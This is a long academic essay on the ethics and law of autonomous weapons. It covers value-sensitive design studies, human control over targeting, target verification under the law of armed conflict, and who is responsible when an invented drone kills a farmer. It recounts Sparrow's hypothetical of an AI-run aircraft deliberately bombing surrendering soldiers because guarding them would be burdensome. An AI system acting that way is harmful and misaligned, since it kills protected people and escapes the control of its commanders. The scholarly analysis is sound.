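Ilse Verdiesen carried out much of the empirical work on these weapons, with support from the Royal Netherlands Army for her doctorate. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports a survey experiment about an armed drone protecting a convoy near Mosul. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed, with four people and large weapon-shaped objects inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The attack kills all four people in the car and five children playing near the road. In one version, a human operates the drone. In another it is autonomous, and in a third it is autonomous and "independently deliberates" between options. Respondents rated nine statements from 0 to 100, such as whether the drone's actions respected human dignity.

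The first group was 239 employees of the Dutch defence ministry, 149 of them military. The second was 294 civilians recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both groups worried more about the autonomous drone and supported the human-operated one more. The defence staff also trusted the autonomous drone less and thought it showed less respect for human dignity. The online civilians saw no difference on either point, although the article's abstract attributes the view about dignity to both groups.

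Defence staff blamed the human-operated drone more than the autonomous one, while the civilians did the reverse. Both groups rated the statement "The drone is to blame for the action". This wording is odd for a drone that somebody is flying, and some respondents may have had the operator in mind. No statement mentioned the engineers, so the survey cannot show whether people regard design as a form of control.

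Verdiesen and colleagues call their work exploratory. They had not tested whether their questions measured the values properly, their samples were Western and unrepresentative, and they conceded that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value. Boshuijzen-van Burken adds that the story is not neutral, because a speeding car near a mountain range will remind soldiers who have served abroad of past danger but will seem remote to most civilians.

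For a later study, Verdiesen recruited 14 specialists from the military, government, research, industry and an NGO, of whom 12 gave usable answers. They considered a scenario in which a drone is protecting soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road. The drone detects movement behind a rock and identifies weapons aimed at the soldiers. The specialists ranked the drone's possible responses, discussed online the values at stake, and then ranked the responses again.

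The participants most preferred that the drone only warn the soldiers. Their second choice was for it to ask permission to fire, and their third was for it to ask permission after identifying the people behind the rock as enemies with 99% confidence. They ranked the two options in which it fired automatically lower, and "none of the options is acceptable" last. After the discussion, the only change was that firing automatically with the 99% identification moved ahead of firing automatically without it. This is weak evidence that discussing values changes minds, because there were only 12 participants and no statistical test.

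Their comments on the 99% figure are more useful. Military participants thought it made the system more reliable, while a computer vision expert thought 99% was too uncertain and that the number made the system harder to understand. If specialists read the same figure in opposite ways, engineers can't assume that a commander will understand a score as they do. An empirical inquiry is a good way to find such differences before the drone is in service.

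Verdiesen then carried out the technical inquiry, but with an unarmed surveillance drone, because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on a weapon. The simulation used three norms: stay inside the area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid a zone of electronic warfare. The team turned each zone into coordinates, and after a flight people would compare the drone's path with those coordinates and report any violation.

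This is a complete path from a norm to a check, but only for limits on a map, the easiest kind to verify. The norms also came from existing military rules, not from the values the specialists had discussed. The simulation therefore leaves out the hardest step, turning a value like "protect civilians" into a requirement the software can satisfy.

### Asking the public to design a bomber

Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, tried to get closer to the trade-offs engineers face. They gave 1,980 Australians a budget to improve two imaginary machines, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. The budget covered only about a quarter of the features on offer.

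For the submarine, 61% chose to have it ask permission whenever it was less than 99% sure it had found a mine, 31% left it fully autonomous, and only 7% wanted it always to ask. For the drone, 28% bought human-assisted decision making, while 40% bought video recordings of the bombings and 39% bought an emergency communication system. The other 72% may still have wanted human control, because the budget forced them to give up things they wanted, and the result depends partly on the prices the researchers set.

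Before the exercise, a third of the participants said they opposed autonomous systems that detect and strike targets. Most of them, 25% of the whole sample, opposed the systems unless they were better than humans at the task. For this group, how well engineers do their work matters more than whether an operator is present.

The exercise also showed that people may choose a feature for reasons other than the value it was meant to serve, which makes it hard to translate values into features. The experts who designed the exercise had included video recordings to serve accountability, but many participants bought them to establish what had happened or to improve the drone later. An engineer who took those purchases as evidence that participants wanted accountability would have misunderstood them.

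### Whether anyone has used it on a fielded weapon

As of early 2023, Boshuijzen-van Burken had found few published accounts, for any technology, of designers going through all three inquiries and producing a working design. She found none for autonomous systems. Verdiesen's thesis covers all three inquiries but ends in a simulation without a weapon, and the Australian machines were imaginary.

The published work closest to a fielded weapon is Mary Cummings's 2006 case study of the Tactical Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. According to Verdiesen, Cummings considered the values in Friedman and Kahn's list and judged human welfare to be fundamental for engineers who develop weapons. The study shows that the values are relevant to a real missile, but not that a manufacturer consulted the people whom an autonomous weapon would affect and changed the weapon as a result. Some company may have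 done so in secret, and Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that practitioners who use value-sensitive design may not write about it, but no one can cite an unpublished case as evidence that the method works.

### Umbrello's two levels of control

Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, uses the same approach to defend a bolder conclusion. In 2021 he proposed combining control through military planning with control through design, and argued that even "full" autonomy stops being a problem when both are in place.

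He takes the planning level from Merel Ekelhof, who described how an air force carries out a strike on a military compound. Before take-off, specialists describe the target and give its coordinates, estimate the likely harm to civilians, choose the weapons and aim point, and forecast the weather. The pilot then flies through rain and cloud to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. The onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot agrees, and the bomb steers itself by GPS. The pilot never sees the target and relies on other people's work for nearly everything important.

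Umbrello concludes that the military organisation has most of the control and the pilot has little, so critics have been looking for it in the wrong place. He argues that an autonomous weapon in the pilot's position would be no freer than the pilot, because the military's plan would limit where it went and what it attacked.

He thinks planning alone is not enough, since a badly designed weapon might still do something nobody intended. He therefore adopts the tracking and tracing conditions at the design level. Planners tell the engineers what the weapon is for and what limits it must respect, and the engineers build it to respond to those intentions. He wants planners to join the design teams, and thinks armies should not buy an autonomous weapon as a finished product and then look for a use for it. If the weapon later kills more civilians than the planners accepted, investigators can trace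 the failure through its design and use. In his view, a weapon that was not responsive enough to the planners' intentions should never have been an option for the mission.

The comparison with the pilot is a good answer to people who imagine that a human in the cockpit always makes the decision. But it works because specialists had already chosen the compound in Ekelhof's example, examined it and estimated what would happen if a bomb hit it. In the pickup case, planners could choose the road and the hour for the drone, but they could not assess in advance a truck that nobody knew about.

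Umbrello admits that his approach has difficulty with weapons that must respond to changing situations, and he thinks this affects ground weapons more than aircraft. But the drone has the same difficulty, because it depends on whether people have already chosen the target rather than on whether the weapon flies.

His treatment of civilian deaths has a similar weakness. He argues that a weapon that kills a civilian within the limits planners accepted has not necessarily escaped their control. That is plausible if the drone destroys a tank and a fragment kills someone nearby, but it doesn't fit the farmer's pickup, which the drone attacked after mistaking it for a target. An estimate of the harm to bystanders around a lawful target does not cover the chance of choosing the wrong target, which in the worked example depended heavily on the traffic.

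Umbrello's conclusion is also conditional. He says that full autonomy is unproblematic as long as strict conditions hold at both levels, and a critic can accept this but argue that the drone doesn't meet them. Umbrello also leaves aside the objection from human dignity, which would remain even if every error could be traced to someone. His argument also doesn't show that adding the engineers' control to the planners' produces control over a strike that neither group considered.

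His practical advice survives these objections. A planner who knew the region might have asked the design team what farmers there carry under tarpaulins.

### Who gets a say

By Friedman's definition, everyone on the road has a stake in the drone, including enemy soldiers, who benefit if it can recognise a surrender. None of them works for the manufacturer or votes in the country that buys the weapon, and nobody could have identified them two years before the strike.

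In earlier work, Umbrello suggested relying mainly on the values of military stakeholders, but hoped the method would make autonomous weapons more acceptable to society. Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that this is inconsistent, since public acceptance would seem to require considering the public's values. But consulting the public at home leaves out the people where the weapons are used. The Australians in her later survey often thought about what the machines could do for Australia. Some wanted the emergency communication system because phone coverage fails during bushfires. That concern is sensible, but people living where the weapons are used would not put it first.

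Designers could consult stand-ins, such as refugees from similar wars and humanitarian workers. Boshuijzen-van Burken also points to the Martens clause, a provision of the law of armed conflict under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians where no specific rule does. Stand-ins could have told engineers that the local police drive pickups, which might have prevented the labelling error in the earlier example. But they can't consent on behalf of the people who live there, so a manufacturer that consulted them would be wrong to claim that the population had agreed.

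Identifying every stakeholder would not tell designers what to do when most stakeholders want something unjust. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argue that the method needs an explicit ethical commitment, because without one designers cannot distinguish moral values from mere preferences and may sacrifice a minority. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry partly answer this objection by treating justice as an objective value in every project, but a design team still has to decide what justice requires when it sets a threshold.

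### Secrecy

An army will not publish its drone's threshold, since an enemy could use it to hide. Outsiders then have to discuss the design so abstractly that they may have little influence on it. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests using hypothetical cases, or holding separate discussions so that classified information doesn't pass between groups.

Hypothetical cases can work for choosing norms, because people don't need secret information to debate whether one civilian vehicle in every ten attacks is too many. But they would need secret test results to find out whether the drone meets the norm, so someone with a security clearance would have to check for them. Verdiesen's method makes part of that check easier, because an inspector can compare a flight path with a set of coordinates without examining the software. Checking target recognition is harder, because the inspector would need to know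 what each target really was.

### Values that conflict or resist code

Jeroen van den Hoven and others call a clash of values in a design "moral overload" and think it encourages invention. A better sensor, for example, might let the drone spare more civilians and also miss fewer tanks. This is a fair reply if such a sensor exists, but the engineers still have to set a threshold for it, and they can't work out where to set it from a list of values.

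Other values may be impossible to translate into a workable design. Umbrello and his co-authors proposed that an "ethical" autonomous weapon is one that functions in accordance with the laws of war and its rules of engagement. Boshuijzen-van Burken thinks they underestimate how hard it is to turn such rules into software. The proportionality rule, for example, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the advantage of destroying one truck depends on what else is happening in the battle. She also thinks that treating the legal rules as the ethical part implies that the rest of the weapon is neutral, although its sensors and thresholds also reflect values.

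A defender of value-sensitive design can answer that engineers don't have to put every value into the software. If the drone cannot judge proportionality, engineers can require a person to do it, or restrict the drone to places where proportionality is rarely in question. That seems right, but it uses value-sensitive design to identify where the engineers' control has to stop.

### Whether to build the weapon at all

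A method for designing better weapons may seem to assume that someone should build them. Boshuijzen-van Burken openly assumes that weapons, including autonomous ones, are not evil in themselves if people use them lawfully and to promote justice, though she acknowledges that others dispute this. Her research received funding from an Australian defence programme, and she concludes that the method could help win public support for developing such weapons. A campaigner might reasonably wonder whether anyone at such a consultation would listen to people who oppose building the weapons at all.

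She wants ethicists and designers to begin with a conceptual inquiry into why anyone would want the weapon, and the method allows them to conclude that nobody should. Verdiesen likewise let the specialists choose "none of the options is acceptable". They ranked it last, but most of them worked on autonomous weapons or in a closely related field, so their ranking is weak evidence of what other people would accept.

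A more telling case comes from the technical phase of her own project, when some researchers did not want to work on a weapon and the team responded by removing the weapon from the example. A manufacturer with a contract to deliver an armed drone would find it much harder to change its design in response to a moral objection. If it cannot, the method is only a way of improving a decision already made.

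### Schwarz on moral agency

All these proposals assume that the people meant to exercise control will remain capable of it. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts this. She argues that working with such systems wears down the capacity for moral judgement that meaningful control requires. The systems are fast and present the world as data to process, and people who work with them come to see a situation in the software's terms. An operator who sees a red box labelled "armed pickup" all day may stop considering whether the people in the truck are farmers.

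If Schwarz is right, a better screen may not be enough, though it is the obvious design response, because the operator would still see only what the software had selected.

The Dutch studies offer tentative evidence both for and against Schwarz's claim. An earlier study, presented in a volume from EuroISME, a European society for military ethics, found that people attributed more capacity to think and plan to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. People who see a weapon this way may be more willing to let it think for them. But the defence staff whom Verdiesen and colleagues surveyed trusted the autonomous drone less, which doesn't look like deference. Testing Schwarz's claim properly would require following people who had worked with such a weapon for months, which neither study did.

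Engineers also work in the system's terms, so her argument may favour them less than it seems to, even though they can spend a week on a threshold while an operator has seconds to decide. They work mostly with false-alarm rates and benchmark scores, and a rate of 0.2% does not bring to mind a person in a truck. Interviewing someone who has driven such a road could correct that, if the interview takes place before the team has fixed the list of classes and someone on the team has the authority to change it.

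## Choosing a kind of target and choosing a particular target

The drone's designers might have learned from interviews what farmers carry under tarpaulins, but they could not have learned about this truck, because its driver loaded the irrigation pipe two years after they had finished. Many critics think that design can never be enough control because engineers choose only kinds of target, not the particular targets that a weapon destroys.

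### The argument from particular circumstances

The objection has three premises:

1. Whether an engagement is justified depends on facts about this target at this moment.
2. People control a decision only if they can respond to the facts it depends on.
3. Engineers cannot know those facts when they design a weapon.

It follows that engineers do not control the engagement, however much they influence it.

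The law of armed conflict supports the first premise. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hotel can meet that test while troops are staying there and no longer meet it once they leave.

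The third premise is also true, but it holds for every target. Nobody at a factory knows when an enemy will fire a missile at a particular ship. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which can be read strictly or loosely.

On the strict reading, people must learn the facts themselves in time to act on them. The engineers fail this test, but so does the commander, who never saw the truck. Hardly anyone could control an engagement by an autonomous weapon in this sense. Some critics would welcome that result, but it doesn't count against engineers in particular. The strict reading also rules out ordinary cases of control. For example, a hospital doctor may leave a standing order for nurses to give adrenaline to any patient with signs of a severe allergic reaction. The doctor never meets most of these patients but still controls an important part of their treatment.

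On the loose reading, it is enough to have arranged for something to respond to the facts. Lawmakers' general rules govern cases the lawmakers never see, and engineers could control an engagement in the same way if the target profile responded to the facts that matter. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini 2021) discusses the philosopher Susanne Burri's suggestion that a conscientious commander should use an autonomous weapon only where the commander can identify sufficient conditions for killing to be permissible. Engineers can apply the same idea to a target profile, which may miss many lawful targets as long as everything that matches it is a lawful target.

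The standing order also shows the limits of this reply. A nurse who realises that a patient is having a panic attack can withhold the injection, even if the doctor never mentioned panic attacks, but the drone would inject everyone with the listed signs. Without a nurse, a general rule is enough only if exceptions are very rare or can be recognised from the listed signs. Whether either condition holds depends on the target.

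### Five targets, from a missile to a man

An incoming missile is the easiest kind of target for engineers to plan for in advance. An officer deciding whether to shoot it down would want to know what it is, how fast it is moving and whether it will hit the ship. Radar measures speed and direction directly. Missiles have no civilian use and carry no crew who might surrender. The main remaining worry is a friendly aircraft that moves like a missile. Engineers who set good limits on speed and heading have already accounted for most of the relevant facts, and an officer with a few seconds to think might add little.

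An active air-defence radar is nearly as easy, because the transmissions that reveal it also make it dangerous. Sari's legal analysis, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), uses the Israeli Harpy as an example. The Harpy confirms its target by a hostile emission, the same feature that defines the category, so a match directly applies the earlier human judgement that hostile radars are lawful targets. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The example is good support for the reply that some signatures occur only on military objects. But the signature is weaker evidence of who is using the radar than of what it is, because friendly radars can resemble enemy ones, and advancing troops might capture an enemy radar and leave it running.

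If the enemy parks the same radar beside a hospital, the Harpy still finds a match because the pulses are the same. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about this because crews can move mobile radars close to schools and hospitals, and a newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours. The radar is still a military objective, but an attack on it may be disproportionate.

Engineers could load a map of hospitals and forbid attacks within 300 metres of them. The weapon would then spare some radars that the army could lawfully attack, which is acceptable if the aim is only to find sufficient conditions. But the map will not show a clinic that opened in a school last week, and it can't help anyone decide when a strike is worth the harm. The ICRC gives the example of an army that attacks enemy radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence network. The army may then count what each strike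 contributes to the whole assault. Destroying an identical radar in another month might achieve very little, but the weapon can't detect that difference from the radar's signal.

Recognition is less certain with a tank, because a weapon usually has to identify it by appearance. Rafael, an Israeli manufacturer, equips its SPICE-250 guided munition with software that learns what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the pilot assigns a particular target to each weapon. Sari considers what would happen if an army instead sent such a weapon to search for whole categories of vehicle. The weapon would use learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability would depend on how well the two correspond.

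Suppose the software correctly identifies a tank, but the crew is climbing out to surrender. The law forbids attacking soldiers who surrender, but the profile "tank" does not include a description of surrender. Engineers would have to add one, and states do not agree on what it should be. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk.

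This case is awkward for the ICRC's proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow them against tanks, although most tanks have people in them. The ICRC discusses surrender under the heading of weapons used against people. But it also wants a supervisor who can intervene, and this might save the crew if the supervisor is paying attention. Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with the problem more directly by treating an occupied vehicle like a person. They would require a human to approve the attack, so that someone can check whether anybody is surrendering or wounded.

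A sensor cannot detect most of the important facts about an armed man. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants them for personal gain, but is a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. A sensor may also fail to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. In August, the ICRC (2026) warned that using autonomous weapons against people might violate the ban on giving "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

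Engineers could narrow the profile to people who are firing at the army's own soldiers. That would be much better than "person with a rifle", because firing at soldiers is strong evidence that someone is a lawful target. But the shooter could drop the gun and raise his hands while the missile is in the air. Human soldiers face that problem too, though a soldier who has not yet fired can recognise a surrender that nobody described beforehand.

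On the loose reading, then, engineers have a strong claim to control over the destruction of the missile and hardly any over the killing of the man. The claim first faces a serious problem in the case of the radar beside the hospital. The radar is still unmistakably a military target, but attacking it could be wrong because of what is near it.

### Who verifies the target

Lawyers have a more exact version of this dispute. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or order an attack must do everything feasible to check that its targets are military objectives. Sari asks when they must do this if the weapon finds its target only after launch.

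Selecting a target usually takes several steps. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders approve broad sets of targets. Staff officers find candidates, build a file on each one and check the intelligence behind it. Others confirm that each target is lawful to attack, and a commander approves a final list. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that what they see is the target on the list. The number of candidates usually shrinks at each stage. An autonomous weapon like the Harpy takes over near the end, after people have set the target category, the profile and how certain a match must be.

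Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed these checks. People can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class, but the duty to verify concerns the actual object in front of the sensor, which might be a lorry. Sari cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, in which appeal judges refused to let the character of a zone justify the attacks made there and insisted on examining specific incidents.

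Nobody can therefore finish verifying the target at launch, because there is no particular object to verify yet. Sari concludes that a weapon may carry out the remaining tasks if it can meet the standard the law sets for people. If human operators could feasibly do these tasks with more confidence, the army must normally involve the operators. But Sari allows an exception when the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection.

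On Sari's view, the engineer's target profile is the means of completing a legal duty, and the threshold is a standard of proof. States disagree about that standard. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty".

Engineers could easily get this wrong, as the invented figures for the town road show. With the threshold at 0.90, only about 18% of the drone's attacks there hit military vehicles, which fails even Norway's test. At 0.95, about 64% do, which would pass Norway's test on average but is hard to call reasonable certainty. Sari also thinks the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. If so, no engineer can choose one correct threshold for every mission.

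The ICRC gives the profile a smaller legal role. In its view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and people must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. The profile describes targets to help a commander predict what the weapon will hit. Engineers must make the profile narrow enough to allow that prediction and explain how weather, darkness or enemy deception could affect it. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander sends a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it.

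The ICRC also says that advance instructions are not enough, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after launch. Weapons should therefore let a person monitor events and intervene. A feature such as automatic deactivation does not fulfil the duty by itself.

Sari objects that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because it allows only people to make the legal assessment, and people can't assess an object that the weapon has not yet found. The ICRC does not believe that all such weapons are unlawful, and it has a partial answer. A commander who knows that every vehicle in a stretch of desert belongs to the enemy's armoured units has already verified whichever one the weapon finds.

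That answer works in few places, and it still relies on the weapon to match objects to the profile correctly. Sari counts the matching as part of verification, while the ICRC would probably call it a technical task. Much of this disagreement is about labels, but it affects what engineers should build. Sari would let them build a weapon for a mixed environment if it could verify targets well enough, while the ICRC would tell them to build for places where the question hardly arises.

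Neither view implies that the engineers verified the pickup. Sari quotes another lawyer, Marco Sassòli, who accepts that planners may be "temporally and geographically removed from the attack" if they define its parameters. But Sassòli adds that they must make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply those parameters, and the drone could not find out what was under the tarpaulin.

### Why good design does not replace operators

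In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini would give "control by design" its own part in a treaty. They want engineers to build weapons that present information in a form people can understand and explain why they propose a particular target. Without this, an operator who approves targets may just be pressing a button. But they deny that such requirements are a "panacea", and they agree with Estonia and Finland that the most critical point is the last interaction between a person and the weapon before it uses force.

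They distinguish five levels of control, adapting a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand.

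One of the first two levels would be compulsory unless states agreed on an exception. States might allow the fourth for systems that shoot down incoming missiles, where there may be no time for approval. The pickup drone is at the fifth, which Amoroso and Tamburrini reject. Limits on area and time do not make it acceptable unless they are so tight that each targeting decision can clearly be traced to a person. If an officer fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks, the officer has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. If a missile searches a box on the map for anything that looks like a tank, Amoroso and Tamburrini think the link between a person and the targeting decision is missing.

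Part of their case is that software makes different mistakes from people, and this point doesn't depend on what engineers can know in advance. In tests with deliberately misleading images, recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall might make one that any soldier would have caught. A person at the end of the process is useful as a second check with different weaknesses.

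The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more precise defence of control in advance. He proposes that commanders control an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and not otherwise. A programmer who sets a threshold might seem to have the same control, since the stricter setting would have spared the truck. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that people can claim this control only if they are confident that the real situation resembles the one they had in mind, and that confidence falls as the battlefield gets more crowded and changeable. An engineer who pictured a gun under the tarpaulin had in mind a relevantly different situation from the one that occurred.

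The weak point in their view is that operators may not know the relevant facts either. Someone asked to approve the strike on the pickup would have seen the same tarpaulin. But an operator can notice that something is unclear and try to find out more, for example by following the truck for ten minutes or asking a patrol to look. Engineers can't do this for a truck they have never heard of, although they can build the drone so that the operator has ten minutes and a usable picture. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that supervision becomes an illusion if the weapon acts too fast or people trust it too readily. Operators' control therefore depends heavily on design, even if design cannot replace it.

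### Engineers who change a weapon during a campaign

The third premise assumes that engineers finish before the fighting starts, but in wartime they often don't. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the British Brimstone missile, which at first could only search for targets by itself. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently required a modification, and the engineers added laser guidance so that a person could select the target. They were responding to a particular war while it was going on, and they used what they knew about it to give the choice of target to someone else.

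Engineers can also change the target profile itself. Suppose the drone's manufacturer has a small team at the army's base that watches each day's footage and loads new settings the next morning. When the team learns that the local police drive pickups, it corrects the labels and retrains the software. When the militia agrees to a truce, the team removes "armed pickup" from the list. These engineers know the road and can respond to events on it, so the argument from particular circumstances is much weaker against them than against the original designers.

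Engineers who choose settings for a particular mission may come closer to having an attacker's legal duties. Sari quotes a test from the British military manual, under which responsibility for precautions depends on whether a person has "any discretion" in how the attack is carried out. The manual applies this test to everyone from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. A programmer who chooses the threshold for tomorrow's mission plausibly has some discretion over the attack. One who set a general default two years ago has a much weaker connection to it. A contractor who only loads settings that an officer has chosen may have no discretion.

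How much control the updates provide depends on how fast the facts change. A truce may last for weeks, so a daily update can take account of it. A mobile radar may move next to a hospital between updates. A tank crew can surrender in seconds, so no update will arrive in time.

Frequent updates also increase the number of legal reviews a weapon needs. The ICRC's test is whether a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets, so even a new threshold or a shorter list of classes would seem to require a review. An army might not be able to review every change thoroughly and still update daily, but if it skipped the reviews, it could send out weapons with an untested profile every day. Engineers could reduce the problem by having lawyers review a permitted range of settings in advance, so that the team at the base can tighten the threshold or drop a class without waiting for another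 review.

Suppose, finally, that an engineer at the base is watching the drone's camera, sees the tarpaulin and raises the threshold to 0.95 before the drone fires. The truck drives on. The engineer has controlled this engagement, but by looking at a particular truck and deciding to spare it, as an operator would.

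## Whether responsibility reaches the engineers

If the engineer at the base had seen the tarpaulin and let the drone fire, that engineer would have to answer for the strike much as an operator would. The original team is harder to judge because they finished their work two years before the drone destroyed the pickup and killed the farmer driving it, and none of them wished a farmer any harm. The question of their responsibility may be about whether they deserve blame, whether a court should punish them, or whether they or their employer should pay the farmer's family, and the answers can differ. Philosophers have written mostly about blame, and lawyers mostly about punishment.

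### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly take the blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), which predates the Article 36 paper of the same name, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that there may be no one to blame when an autonomous weapon kills. He holds that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. In his view, an army that ignores this requirement treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that every war has accidents for which no one is to blame, but objects to weapons that would make this normal.

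In Sparrow's example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but none that could justify it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

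Sparrow starts with the people who designed and programmed the aircraft, and thinks it fair to blame them only if they were negligent. He gives two reasons why they may not have been. The manufacturer may have told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. The second reason, which matters more to him, is that a machine autonomous in his sense learns from experience and may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The more autonomous it is, the weaker their connection to what it does. At some point, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

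Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target. If the aircraft does, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and a court would be punishing an officer for something outside the officer's control. Sparrow argues that people could punish the machine itself only if it could suffer in a way that would move them to sympathy, and he believes that machines never will. He compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too young to be held responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who is blamed.

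A warning passes responsibility to the buyer only as far as the buyer understands it. Suppose the drone's makers truthfully tell the army that the drone attacked 2% of civilian vehicles in tests. A commander may not realise that on a busy town road, as in the worked example, about four in five attacks would then hit civilians. Engineers who can calculate that figure but leave it out of the warning have not handed over the responsibility. A warning also does not excuse every sale, since a carmaker who admits that the brakes sometimes fail should still fix them.

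The point about learning hardly applies to the drone, which stopped learning before delivery. Sparrow himself says that weapons that merely act without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His argument better fits a weapon run by a general-purpose AI model, because the model may interpret an order in a way that no one foresaw. But engineers who release such a model know that it will sometimes make mistakes of this kind, even though they can't predict the particular ones, and people often blame each other for taking such risks.

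Other critics think Sparrow is too quick to rule out holding the commander responsible. An essay from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that, for a wide class of these weapons, at least one person can usually be held morally responsible for a war crime. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly says that someone is almost always obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for what follows. If these critics are right, someone is responsible for the farmer's death, though the engineers might still share the blame with the officer who sent the drone.

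### Three reasonable decisions

When many people contribute to a harm, it may also be hard to hold any one of them responsible, even if they were all careful and nobody would call the machine they worked on an agent. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing.

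A few more invented details show how this could happen with the pickup. A labeller classifying photographs of trucks followed instructions to mark a covered load as a weapon if its shape fitted a gun. The instructions included this rule because earlier drones had missed guns hidden under covers. The programmer considered a threshold of 0.92 but chose 0.90 because the drone missed several more rocket launchers in tests at 0.92. The manager cancelled a two-week trial in farming country because the army planned to use the drone in the desert and was losing soldiers while it waited.

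The farmer's truck scored 0.93. If the labeller had been more cautious, it would have scored 0.91, and the drone would still have fired. The drone would also have fired if the programmer had set the threshold at 0.92 with the same labels. Only both changes together would have saved the farmer. The labeller and the programmer can therefore each truthfully say that acting differently would not have prevented the death. The manager can say that the trial might not have revealed the problem.

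None of them was negligent, and none knew enough about the others' decisions to see how they would combine. The same difficulty arises in ordinary air strikes, so it doesn't depend on the drone's autonomy. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the legal scholar Marta Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how everyone behind a mistaken strike can feel blameless. The officer who estimated the casualties feels that the commander demanded a low figure, and the commander relied on the estimate. Software adds more people to this chain, many of whom never meet. Bo thinks the number of people involved is only part of the problem, because software also shapes the decisions of the people who use it.

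Still, the three decisions don't show that nobody was at fault. Someone wrote the labelling instructions, and someone decided that no one needed to check how the labels and the threshold would work together. If the company knew that such choices interact, its failure to assign anyone to check them may be the real fault.

### Sharing responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, thinks collective responsibility can help. On his account, each person is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. He does not mean that a company or an army bears the blame in place of its members.

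Miller explains this through joint action. People act jointly if each intentionally does their part and correctly believes that together they will achieve an end they all share. Each must also have that end only because the others do. In his example, a soldier reports a man digging some distance away. Analysts study drone video and conclude that he is laying a bomb, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. They all share responsibility for killing him, although only the operator fired.

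The shared end is harder to find among people who build a weapon. The programmer and the manager both wanted a drone that destroys armed pickups, and each relied on the other to produce it. A labeller paid by the photograph through an agency may want only the money, and may not know that the pictures are for a weapon. Nobody on the team aimed to destroy this truck or to kill any farmer.

Miller offers another argument for holding engineers responsible: people who knew, or should have known, that a weapon might act unpredictably and decided to use it anyway are responsible for the resulting harm, and designers and manufacturers who had this information share that responsibility. He also invokes the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back when they know too little about a technology's possible harm. On his view, besides doing their own part well, engineers have to find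 out what is uncertain about the weapon and tell the people who will use it, and they may have to oppose its release. Miller also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon that operators cannot override, and he thinks armies should not use one.

This applies to an engineer who knew that covered loads confused the drone and said nothing. It applies to the three people in the example only if they should have known how their choices would combine, and Miller's theory doesn't settle how much each of them should have found out. Miller writes mainly about the use of weapons and says little about their design.

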